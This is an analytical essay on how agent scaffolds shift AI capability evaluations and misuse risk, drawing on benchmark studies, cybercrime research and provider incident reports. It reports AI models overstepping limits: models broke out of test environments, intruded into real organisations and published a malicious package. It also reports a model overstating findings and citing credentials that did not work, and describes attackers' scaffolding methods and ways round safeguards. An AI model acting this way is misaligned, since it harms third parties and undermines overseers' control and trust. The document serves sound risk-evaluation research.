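*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. GAIA has three levels of difficulty, and 53 of the questions came from the easiest and 86 from the middle one. The first scaffold was the simple loop. In the second, a planner broke the question down, an actor did the work with tools, and a rater checked the answer and could send it back. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then carried it out in a fresh session. A single model played all the roles in each run. Five models tried every question three times with each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 runs finished.

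The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions. It leaves out runs that a software fault cut short.

| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 |
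| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap was 25 points for Haiku and 13 for Sonnet, but only 3 to 6 for the other three models. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points may be due to chance, since no two of its scores differed reliably, and the largest of three noisy scores would exceed the smallest even if the scaffold had no effect.

Before collecting data, Starace publicly predicted that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds. Results on the easier questions fitted this prediction, but on the harder ones Opus gained more than any other model from a better scaffold. Replacing the simple loop with the planner, actor and rater added 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. The stronger of these three models gained more, whether measured in points or odds, as expected if models and scaffolds are complements. The pattern did not extend to other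 companies' models, since GPT-5.5 had the best score with the simple loop and gained the least.

One of the experiment's several flaws may explain why the prediction failed. The simple loop came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's 28-point difference therefore reflects a change of tools as well as design. It is fairer to compare the two scaffolds with identical tools. Between those, Opus's scores on the harder questions differed by 1.3 points, Sonnet's by 3.5 and Haiku's by 26. The rater helped Haiku, the weakest Claude model, the most, which is the pattern expected of substitutes and the one Starace originally predicted. Gemini, however, scored 11 points higher without the rater, so the pattern is not general.

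The software fault ended 314 runs early, all with Claude models in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Opus's gap on the harder questions shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures and grows to 31 if they all count as successes. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning to save money. Scaffolds that force a model to plan may have made up for this, so the gaps could well be smaller in ordinary use.

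### Large gaps on a public leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of many models, often with more than one scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues used it to compare a general scaffold, in which the model does everything by writing Python code, with scaffolds built mostly for particular benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues equate this with roughly two years of model progress, because the price of a given level of performance typically falls tenfold each year.

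Most of the specialised scaffolds also raised accuracy, though some used many more tokens to do so. The effect depended on the benchmark. On one set of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether scaffolds or models explain more of the variation in scores. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of it, and adding the scaffold improved the fit more than adding the model did. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger set of results from the same leaderboard, without adjusting for cost, and found no sign that either varied more than the other. A claim that scaffolds matter more than models therefore depends on the method of analysis.

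How much the scaffold changes a score also depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. The minimal scaffold was a loop with no retries or checks, and the fullest one compressed old material, checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal scaffold to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by only 2.5 to 5. However, Zhang and colleagues chose these models because their coding scores were already close. With one weak and one strong model, changing the model could easily have made more difference than changing the scaffold.

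A large gap can also mean that the baseline was bad. Zhang and colleagues cite leaderboard figures in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34% of a small set of software tasks in the general scaffold and 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold made for such work. GPT-5 went from 12% to 46%. The general scaffold already had tools, so these gaps do not come from adding tools to a bare model. Gundlach and colleagues also warn of the opposite problem, that some specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmark so closely that they would do less well elsewhere.

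### Scores, rankings and individual tasks

If scaffolds shifted every model's score by the same amount, evaluators could add a fixed correction. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested a similar idea by predicting an agent's score on a whole benchmark from its results on some of the tasks, using data from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The best predictions captured 90% of the variation in scores when only the agent in question was missing from the data, but 65% when every agent with the same scaffold was missing. In the second case, the predictions still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

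The drop was even larger, to 54%, when Ndzomga held back a random fifth of the agents, so new scaffolds can't be its only cause. Still, rankings clearly held up better than scores. But evaluators of dangerous capabilities need the score, because they have to compare it with a threshold.

Ndzomga ranked combinations of a model and a scaffold, so the stability of those rankings doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues' warning that a model ranked 20th with one scaffold could come 3rd with another. On a scale from 0 to 1, Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks ranked fixed combinations with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the models themselves with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of extra tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model rankings by at most about 0.1, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having tried so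 few scaffolds.

Two scaffolds can also produce the same score while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds on a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, yet the outcomes differed on 12 of 39 tasks. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model worked on software faults in five scaffolds. It fixed 147 faults in the best scaffold and 184 different faults across all five. Part of the increase must be luck, since five runs with a single scaffold would also fix more faults than one run. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous task has good reason to try several scaffolds, even if their average scores are equal.

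### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into the scaffolds of their programming products, Claude Code and Codex, so many people expected them to beat the plainer scaffolds that METR uses to estimate time horizons. METR published a test of this in February 2026. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own scaffold. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several propose what to do, and several more rate the proposals.

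Claude Code did better than the simple loop in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap sample is a simulated rerun of the test using the results already collected. For a test with 100 tasks, the analyst draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks come up two or three times and about 37 never come up. The analyst works out both scaffolds' time horizons from this sample and notes which is longer. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the winner depends on which tasks happened to be in the test.

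Claude Code won 50.7% of the time, about what a coin toss would give, whereas a clearly better scaffold would win nearly every time. Codex looks somewhat worse than Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant. The percentages show how consistently one scaffold came out ahead, not by how much, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

To check its results, METR read through tasks on which the products had done much worse, and rescored some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. It also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the result. Earlier, less thorough tests with other models had not found major improvements either.

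The main limitation is that people usually work alongside these products, and METR's tasks gave the model nobody to work with. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A person checking the work might have caught this. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version that may be better suited to OpenAI's scaffold. METR doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would mean that the measured time horizon was a substantial underestimate.

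Because each model had a different pair of scaffolds, the test can't show whether scaffolds and models are complements or substitutes. But it suggests that a competent, inexpensive loop can be good enough to measure what a recent model does alone.

### Adding tools and polishing the loop

All the scaffolds METR compared had tools, so its finding does not mean that tests of bare models are nearly right. Giving a bare model tools can have a much larger effect than replacing a good loop with a commercial product, as it did for Fable 5.1 on Chartography. Without tools, a model can't run the program it has just repaired to see whether the repair works. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the scaffolds they studied would "look comparatively amazing" next to a baseline without tools.

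But a scaffold can lower a model's score if it makes an easy task harder. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a test in which models had to write a missing piece of a program. Without a scaffold, the model received the relevant file in its prompt, but with one it had to open the file itself and finish within ten steps. A 32-billion-parameter model did better without the scaffold and needed a limit of 75 steps to do as well with it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the same scaffold scored 24.5 with it and 5.9 without it. Training a model inside a scaffold can evidently leave it dependent on that scaffold, in which case a test of the bare model would miss most of what it can do.

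Improving an existing scaffold can also raise a model's score substantially. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and got about 33%. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. The simple scaffold already had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, so the 29-point gap is not the effect of adding a scaffold, though it is sometimes quoted that way. The better scaffolds typically gave the model more computation and included knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the fault, writing tests and trying again.

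The 62.2% is also the best of many attempts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found nine scaffolds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public leaderboard, with scores from 33.6% to 63.4%. One company submitted its product with this model on three different dates, and it fixed 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 faults. Some of the apparent difference between scaffolds may therefore come from how long people had worked on them.

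Specialisation probably explains some of the contrast with METR's result. Developers can tune a SWE-bench scaffold to one kind of task, whereas Claude Code and Codex have to handle almost anything a programmer asks. If this explanation is right, METR's comparison is a reasonable guide to how much a general product adds to a general loop, but not to how much a specialised scaffold could add. Someone who wants to attack one kind of system can also build a scaffold specialised for that task.

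Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an older model, from 2024, while METR tested models from the second half of 2025. By then, developers may have trained models to do much of what the scaffolds had previously done.

### Whether training absorbs the scaffold

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best one, a gap of 33 points. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), it scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python that give a model only a command line and a simple loop. SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models for that reason. In OpenHands, a far richer scaffold, the same model scored 77.6%. The public leaderboard that Liu and colleagues downloaded in July 2026 had entries from 2023 to 2025, and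 the top two scored 79.2%. So simple scaffolds did much better than forecast, and the best scaffolds on the leaderboard did somewhat worse.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar change. On the same family of benchmarks, the advantage of the best scaffolds over a minimal one peaked at almost 40% in late 2024. Until then, a new model in a minimal scaffold typically did worse than the best agent built on the previous generation of models. In AISI's later tests the gap showed signs of narrowing, as one would expect if scaffolds and models are substitutes.

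Switching from SWE-agent to EPAM's product on the leaderboard added 19 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4, which also fits this pattern. The evidence is observational, since different teams built and submitted these systems. Some other pairs of scaffolds reversed in rank when the model changed.

Scores could also converge because few solvable tasks remain. The ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified all failed to fix the same 51 of its 500 faults, so a score in the high seventies leaves little room for a better scaffold to improve it. AISI mentions this possibility, and also that scaffold developers may need time to catch up with new models. Results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, give some support to these explanations. Zhang and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. On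 SWE-bench Verified, a richer scaffold raised the same model's score by less than a point.

Evidence from machine-learning engineering points more clearly to substitution. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study from Apple, compared a plain coding session with a scaffold that searches through a tree of possible solutions. The search helped weaker models, but stronger ones did as well or better in the plain session. The study suggests that developers had trained models to plan and correct themselves, so the extra structure no longer helped and sometimes made performance worse.

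*Training with Harnesses* (2026) shows more directly how a scaffold can lower a model's score. It trained models with a scaffold and then removed it. On legal and mathematical problems, the trained models did as well without the scaffold as with it, or better. One legal test asked which criminal charge fitted a case. The scaffold looked up similar charges, which tended to cluster around obvious but wrong answers, while the trained model had learned to compare the candidates itself. Putting the scaffold back interfered with that comparison. An evaluator who reuses last year's scaffold with a new model may therefore lower its score and make an underestimate of its capabilities worse.

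Some of the help a scaffold provides is harder to replace with training. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, the models that did worse than a scaffolded system of the same size did not catch up with more data, different data or longer training. The paper also gives a theoretical setting in which, under standard assumptions about what such models can compute, no amount of training could close the gap. Training also can't replace access to outside systems, such as a company's server.

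So as models improve, scaffolds that supply planning and self-checking will probably lose value, while those that supply access will probably keep theirs. The effect also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues found that better models gained less from scaffolds in software repair but more in open-ended programming. This may be because open-ended work has fewer established routines for developers to train on, though nobody seems to have tested this.

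### Scaffolds that models design

People have written most scaffolds by hand, which takes time and expertise. During 2026, several research groups had models do it instead. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes one way:

1. A coding agent reads the code of earlier scaffolds and the records of what happened when a model used them.
2. It works out what went wrong and writes a new scaffold.
3. The system tests the new scaffold on a set of tasks and adds the code and records to the collection.
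4. The agent starts again with the larger collection.

Another such system, Agentic Harness Engineering, raised GPT-5.4's score on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that long-term memory added 5.6 points, tools 3.3, and the software between the model and its tools 2.2, while the new instructions to the model lowered the score by 2.3 points. This fits the idea that recent models need less advice about how to work but still benefit from things they can't supply themselves. The finished scaffold also helped models from four families, so an attacker might not need to design a new one for each model.

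These gains are hard to compare. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) notes that each method has its own starting scaffold, budget and scoring rules, and that one starting from a poor scaffold has more to gain. Searching for a better scaffold also takes a lot of computation. *HarnessFlow* (2026) explains that the number of possible designs is unlimited, and that judging each one means running an agent through complete tasks.

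*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) has the most informative experiment on whether models and scaffolds are complements, because its baseline had no scaffold. In 72 runs, strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weaker model scored about 0.49 alone, 0.76 on average with a scaffold, and 0.91 with the best one. Every run beat the baseline. The gains were smaller when stronger models used the scaffolds, because those models made fewer errors that a scaffold could correct, and a carelessly written scaffold could spoil correct answers. Scaffolding and the capability of the model that uses it are therefore substitutes.

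The quality of a scaffold depended mainly on which model wrote it and how much reasoning that model did. Better models therefore make inventing scaffolds more productive, which is very close to what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg meant by innovational complementarity. A new model may need less help from a scaffold than its predecessors did and also be better at writing scaffolds.

The two effects combine for older models. A weak model has the most to gain from a good scaffold, and the models that design scaffolds keep improving after evaluators have finished testing it. Its developer could search for good scaffolds before release, but only with the design models available at the time. The resulting score would be out of date once a better model could write the scaffold, even if the older model's weights hadn't changed.

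## Whether harmful use attracts the complements it needs

A good scaffold adds to deployed risk only if people who mean harm can get one (premise 3). In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, users build complements when they expect to profit. They also depend on knowledge spreading and on some coordination with the maker of the core technology, and even honest firms coordinate badly. Criminals and spies are at a disadvantage to software companies in some of these respects, but not all.

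### Profit without investors

Many criminals have a strong financial incentive. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, brings attackers more than a billion dollars a year.

Criminals have far fewer of the other complements. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) compares the people who trade on cybercrime forums to small technology start-ups that have no outside investors, no research budget and few reliable ways to share what they learn. Law enforcement and competition from the legitimate technology industry also drain away skilled people. As a result, forum members rarely produce anything technically new. They are much better at adapting other people's mature products and making money from them.

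Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages to see what these people did with AI. They found 97,895 relevant threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025, and closely read about 3,200 of them. Sellers had advertised many "Dark AI" chatbots, supposedly retrained for crime, but they found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. People who said they had built one of them conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Experienced members saved time with ordinary chatbots, mostly on routine programming. For attack tools, forum members still relied on ready-made scripts that had circulated for years.

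The largest effects were in activities that criminals had already automated, such as websites that game search engines, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. No community formed to share ways of building malware with language models.

Successful criminals may keep quiet, so forum posts could understate what they achieve. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers would have had a strong reason to advertise a method that worked. Their study also leaves out states and organised crime groups, which have more money and better ways to coordinate.

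### Borrowed tools and purpose-built ones

When honest businesses already want a complement, criminals don't have to pay to invent it. Coding agents, web search and connectors (which link a model to other programs) exist because legitimate customers pay for them. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a person, others usually told them to use the agents that ordinary companies already sell. Since those agents met the need, no market for a criminal version developed.

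Records from a model provider show the same habit. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of them had misused Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. However, people who used only the chat window scored about the same as those who used Claude Code, so having a coding agent did not by itself distinguish the most dangerous users. An actor's assessed technical skill also correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The highest-scoring accounts were more likely to use the model inside a network they had already entered, rather than only to prepare an attack.

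The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this rise. The score measures how concerning the activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for misuse in general.

Other complements are useful mainly for harm, so an attacker has to build them or find someone who has. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an apparently Russian espionage group whose automated workflows altered its malware whenever security products detected it. A state can pay for this kind of work without expecting a profit, but most forum members can't. Some complements, such as laboratory skill, also can't be copied like software. Premise 3 is therefore much more likely to hold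 for general-purpose software than for complements specific to one kind of harm.

### What $36 of computing added

An attacker can also improve a borrowed system cheaply. Wei and colleagues measured the possible improvement using Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model with public weights, in an existing scaffold for security exercises. In each exercise, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The main test used 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students, and the agent solved 58% of them when given one attempt of up to 20 steps at each.

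The experiment gave the agent 8 hours on an H100, a processor common in AI data centres, at a cost of less than $36. The agent could use this time to make more attempts, take more steps per attempt, revise its own instructions after a failure, train on its own successes, or redesign its workflow. It got no help from people or a stronger model. The best of these options raised the success rate from 58% to over 81%, a relative improvement of more than 40%.

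Most of that improvement came from repeated attempts. The best option, revising the instructions after each failure, solved about 81% of the exercises within ten attempts, compared with about 80% when the instructions stayed the same. The headline figure compares one attempt with as many as 15, so a test that already allows many attempts would have captured nearly all of the improvement. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI had already allowed 12 attempts in its cybersecurity tests of o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic had allowed 30 in its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But none of the earlier evaluations they reviewed let the agent revise its instructions, train itself or redesign its workflow.

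Retrying also has limits. If every attempt at every exercise had an independent 58% chance of success, ten attempts would solve practically all of them. The agent still failed on about a fifth, so there were some exercises it could rarely or never solve.

Longer attempts helped even less on harder material. Raising the limit from 10 steps to 30 increased the average number of school exercises solved in one attempt from 17.3 to 20.9 out of 36. The number rose only from 2 to 2.5 out of 40 on Cybench, which draws on other hacking competitions, and from 5.1 to 6.8 out of 200 on a set from a New York University competition. The $36 therefore bought a large improvement on a set of exercises the model could already solve about half of, but the study gives no reason to expect a 40% gain on every security task.

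### Success signals and second chances

Repeated attempts are useful only if the attacker can tell which one worked. This is often obvious in security tasks, because the attacker either gets into the system or does not. Wei and colleagues argue that such clear signals, together with the money at stake, make hacking unusually well suited to self-improving agents.

The attacker also needs a target that stays the same after a failed attempt. An agent can study a program copied onto the attacker's own computer any number of times, but some login pages lock the account after several wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues call the first kind of target non-stateful and the second stateful.

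A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure has a probability q of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. If attempts are independent and the attacker can keep going until one of these things happens, the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + q(1 − p))

For an attack that works one time in ten, the formula gives these results:

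| Chance that a failure ends the attack (q) | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even fairly poor detection removes most of the benefit of trying again. The first row corresponds to an evaluation that allows unlimited attempts on an unchanging target, and the last row corresponds to one that allows a single attempt.

For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues counted only the first attempt, which ruled out retrying and revising instructions after a failure. More steps still helped, but only up to about 40. The other options, training the agent or searching for a better workflow beforehand, both used much more of the budget. Collecting successful runs, training on them and checking the result took 7.1 of the 8 hours. An attacker would also need practice exercises that resembled the real target.

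Fraud avoids some of these limits because the fraudster has many targets. If one person ignores a message, the next may know nothing about it, and a payment is a clear sign of success. This may partly explain why Hughes and colleagues found more change in scams and bot accounts than in technical hacking.

### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as the move from looking for weaknesses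 to exploiting them. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Very little of the technology was new. The group mostly connected standard open-source security tools to Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. It also built a framework that divided the work into tasks, tracked progress and combined the results. Anthropic describes this work as "integration rather than novel capabilities". The operators also had to deceive the model by claiming to work for security firms carrying out defensive tests.

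A test of the bare model would have missed nearly everything that happened, but an evaluator could have assembled similar parts, because almost all the parts the attackers used were public. The case is good evidence that capable attackers obtain complements, but much weaker evidence that they have complements evaluators could not have foreseen.

The model also frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords or other credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. All the figures come from Anthropic, which could see only the group's use of Claude. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that such uses of AI often fail, and they doubt that the reported efficiency gains make a significant difference.

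Still, how the group combined its tools seems to have mattered. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 of the attack techniques in their classification, more than the median account's 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts used. The group stood out because its system carried an operation from one stage to the next with little human help. Guru and colleagues expect this kind of scaffolding to become the main difference between high-risk and low-risk actors as the individual techniques become common.

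The method then spread quickly. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it in every class of actor it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone. Anyone can now download attack frameworks that reproduce much of the scaffolding, so later users don't have to build their own as the original group did. Copying a framework is much easier than redesigning a factory, which is what delayed the gains from electric motors.

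This seems to conflict with the forum study, which found little disruption. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases and warns that they are not typical. Hughes and colleagues sampled what ordinary forum members discussed, mostly before the spread. A few actors may well have gained a lot while most gained little. If so, average use is a poor guide to deployed risk, because a few serious attackers can do most of the damage.

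### A connection left open by mistake

In 2026 Claude models reached real organisations' systems during tests without being asked to. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six such runs, involving three models, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and did have access.

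The models got into the real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Nobody had given them a new scaffold for attacking outside organisations. An ordinary internet connection, which any attacker has, was the complement that made the intrusions possible.

The models built some tools for themselves. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. A connection can therefore be more useful to a capable model than to a weak one, because the capable model can make the other tools it needs.

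These incidents also show how an attacker can get second chances even when each target remembers a failed attack. An attacker with no particular target in mind can move on from a well-defended organisation to a careless one. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusions. But the models found these victims by looking for weaknesses, so we can infer little from them about the average company's defences.

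In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and revised its explanation. It had first accepted that the models mostly believed they were in a simulation, but now concluded that they had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish their tasks. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Premise 3 is about people who want to cause harm, but here a complement led to harm that nobody wanted to cause.

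Models also got out when no connection had been left open. Anthropic contrasts its cases with one that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, in which models found their own way out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, in another case, testers at AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access before the model took unauthorised actions online.

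All of Anthropic's incidents occurred without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released models. It later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what the models can do once connected than of what a member of the public could do with them.

### What defenders build

Defenders can use the same complements. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which its staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a way to reach other users' data by chaining five steps, using less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 in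 tokens, and AISI fixed the flaws.

The main resource required was staff time. The easiest method to start was having a commercial coding agent read the platform's source code, but this produced many false or exaggerated warnings. Only experienced engineers could sort them, so this method took more human time than any other. An autonomous agent that tried attacks and a security researcher working with a coding agent gave more conclusive results.

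Defenders can retry more easily than attackers. By working on a copy, AISI could let its agents fail repeatedly without disrupting users, whereas an outsider would usually have to try the live system. Defenders can also read the source code and repair the weaknesses they find. But they have to fix many, while an attacker may need only one, and an intruder with a researcher's access could have paid the same £150.

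Monitoring affects how many chances the intruder gets. AISI had also copied its real defences. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. In the simple model above, replacing the first system with the second raises q. A capability test on a network without monitoring leaves out this complement on the defender's side, just as a test of a bare model leaves out the attacker's complements.

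AISI's exercise was a single case carried out by unusually skilled staff, so it can't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. But where better tools help defenders find flaws before attackers do, the risk from deployed systems rises less than capability does.

### Monitored access and open weights

When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can watch how people use it and cut them off. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign as it identified them over a ten-day investigation. Companies can also give defenders more access than they give other users. Guru and colleagues describe a programme that lets verified security professionals continue work that Anthropic's safeguards might otherwise restrict.

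Some evidence suggests that these controls work. Hughes and colleagues found that, after late 2024, forum members complained that methods for getting round the main chatbots' safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. The attackers in the cyber operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no such activity on Fable or Mythos, its more capable and more heavily protected models, though it could count only the misuse it detected.

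But a provider often acts after the damage has begun. The espionage group had already entered several organisations by the time it lost its accounts. Stolen access also makes an attacker look like a legitimate customer. Anthropic reports that criminals stole a company's key for using AI models and attacked other organisations with it for about three weeks.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a model's weights are public, nobody can restrict access to the model or filter the inputs and outputs of private copies.

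Many criminals still preferred the monitored models. According to Hughes and colleagues, forum members told one another that the open models they could run themselves were much worse, ran slower and needed a lot of hardware. This quality gap limits the risk while it lasts, but complements can narrow it. Wei and colleagues improved an open model for under $36, and in the experiments where strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, the weaker ones gained the most. An open model's score at release is therefore especially likely to become an underestimate.

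## When evaluations overstate what happens in use

According to premise 5, no opposite error of similar size cancels the undercount. The economics behind premise 1 gives some reason to doubt this, because in the productivity J-curve firms invest for years before they see any returns. If language models follow the same path, a model's score at release may be lower than what people will eventually achieve with it but higher than what they achieve now. In the formula s = u − g + e, the shortfall g would then be negative for today's users and positive for later ones.

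### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence comes from software. SWE-bench Verified scores each code change automatically by running the project's tests. In a real project, maintainers also read every proposed change and decide whether to merge it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes roughly as they normally would. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests.

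Maintainers disagree with each other, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

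Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the reported fault or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Poor style would not matter to an attacker, because a badly written exploit works just as well. The gap between test scores and real use would therefore probably be smaller for hacking.

METR does not think the gap shows a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The benchmark overstated what the models delivered unaided, but it also left out reviewer feedback, a complement that could have improved their work.

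Automatic grading can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular change may reject other correct solutions. METR had its maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 faults, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of the faults. In this sample, lenient grading was clearly the larger problem.

### Faster coding and finished software

In early 2025 the best models could fix 40% to 52% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. In a randomised trial that METR ran at about that time, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Anyone who had predicted a large speed-up from the benchmark would have been wrong even about the direction of the effect.

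That result no longer describes current tools. In an update, METR (2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

The true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speed-ups of about 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the developer.

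Speeding up a task may still add little to what users receive. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

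| What the developers produced | Output after adoption, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
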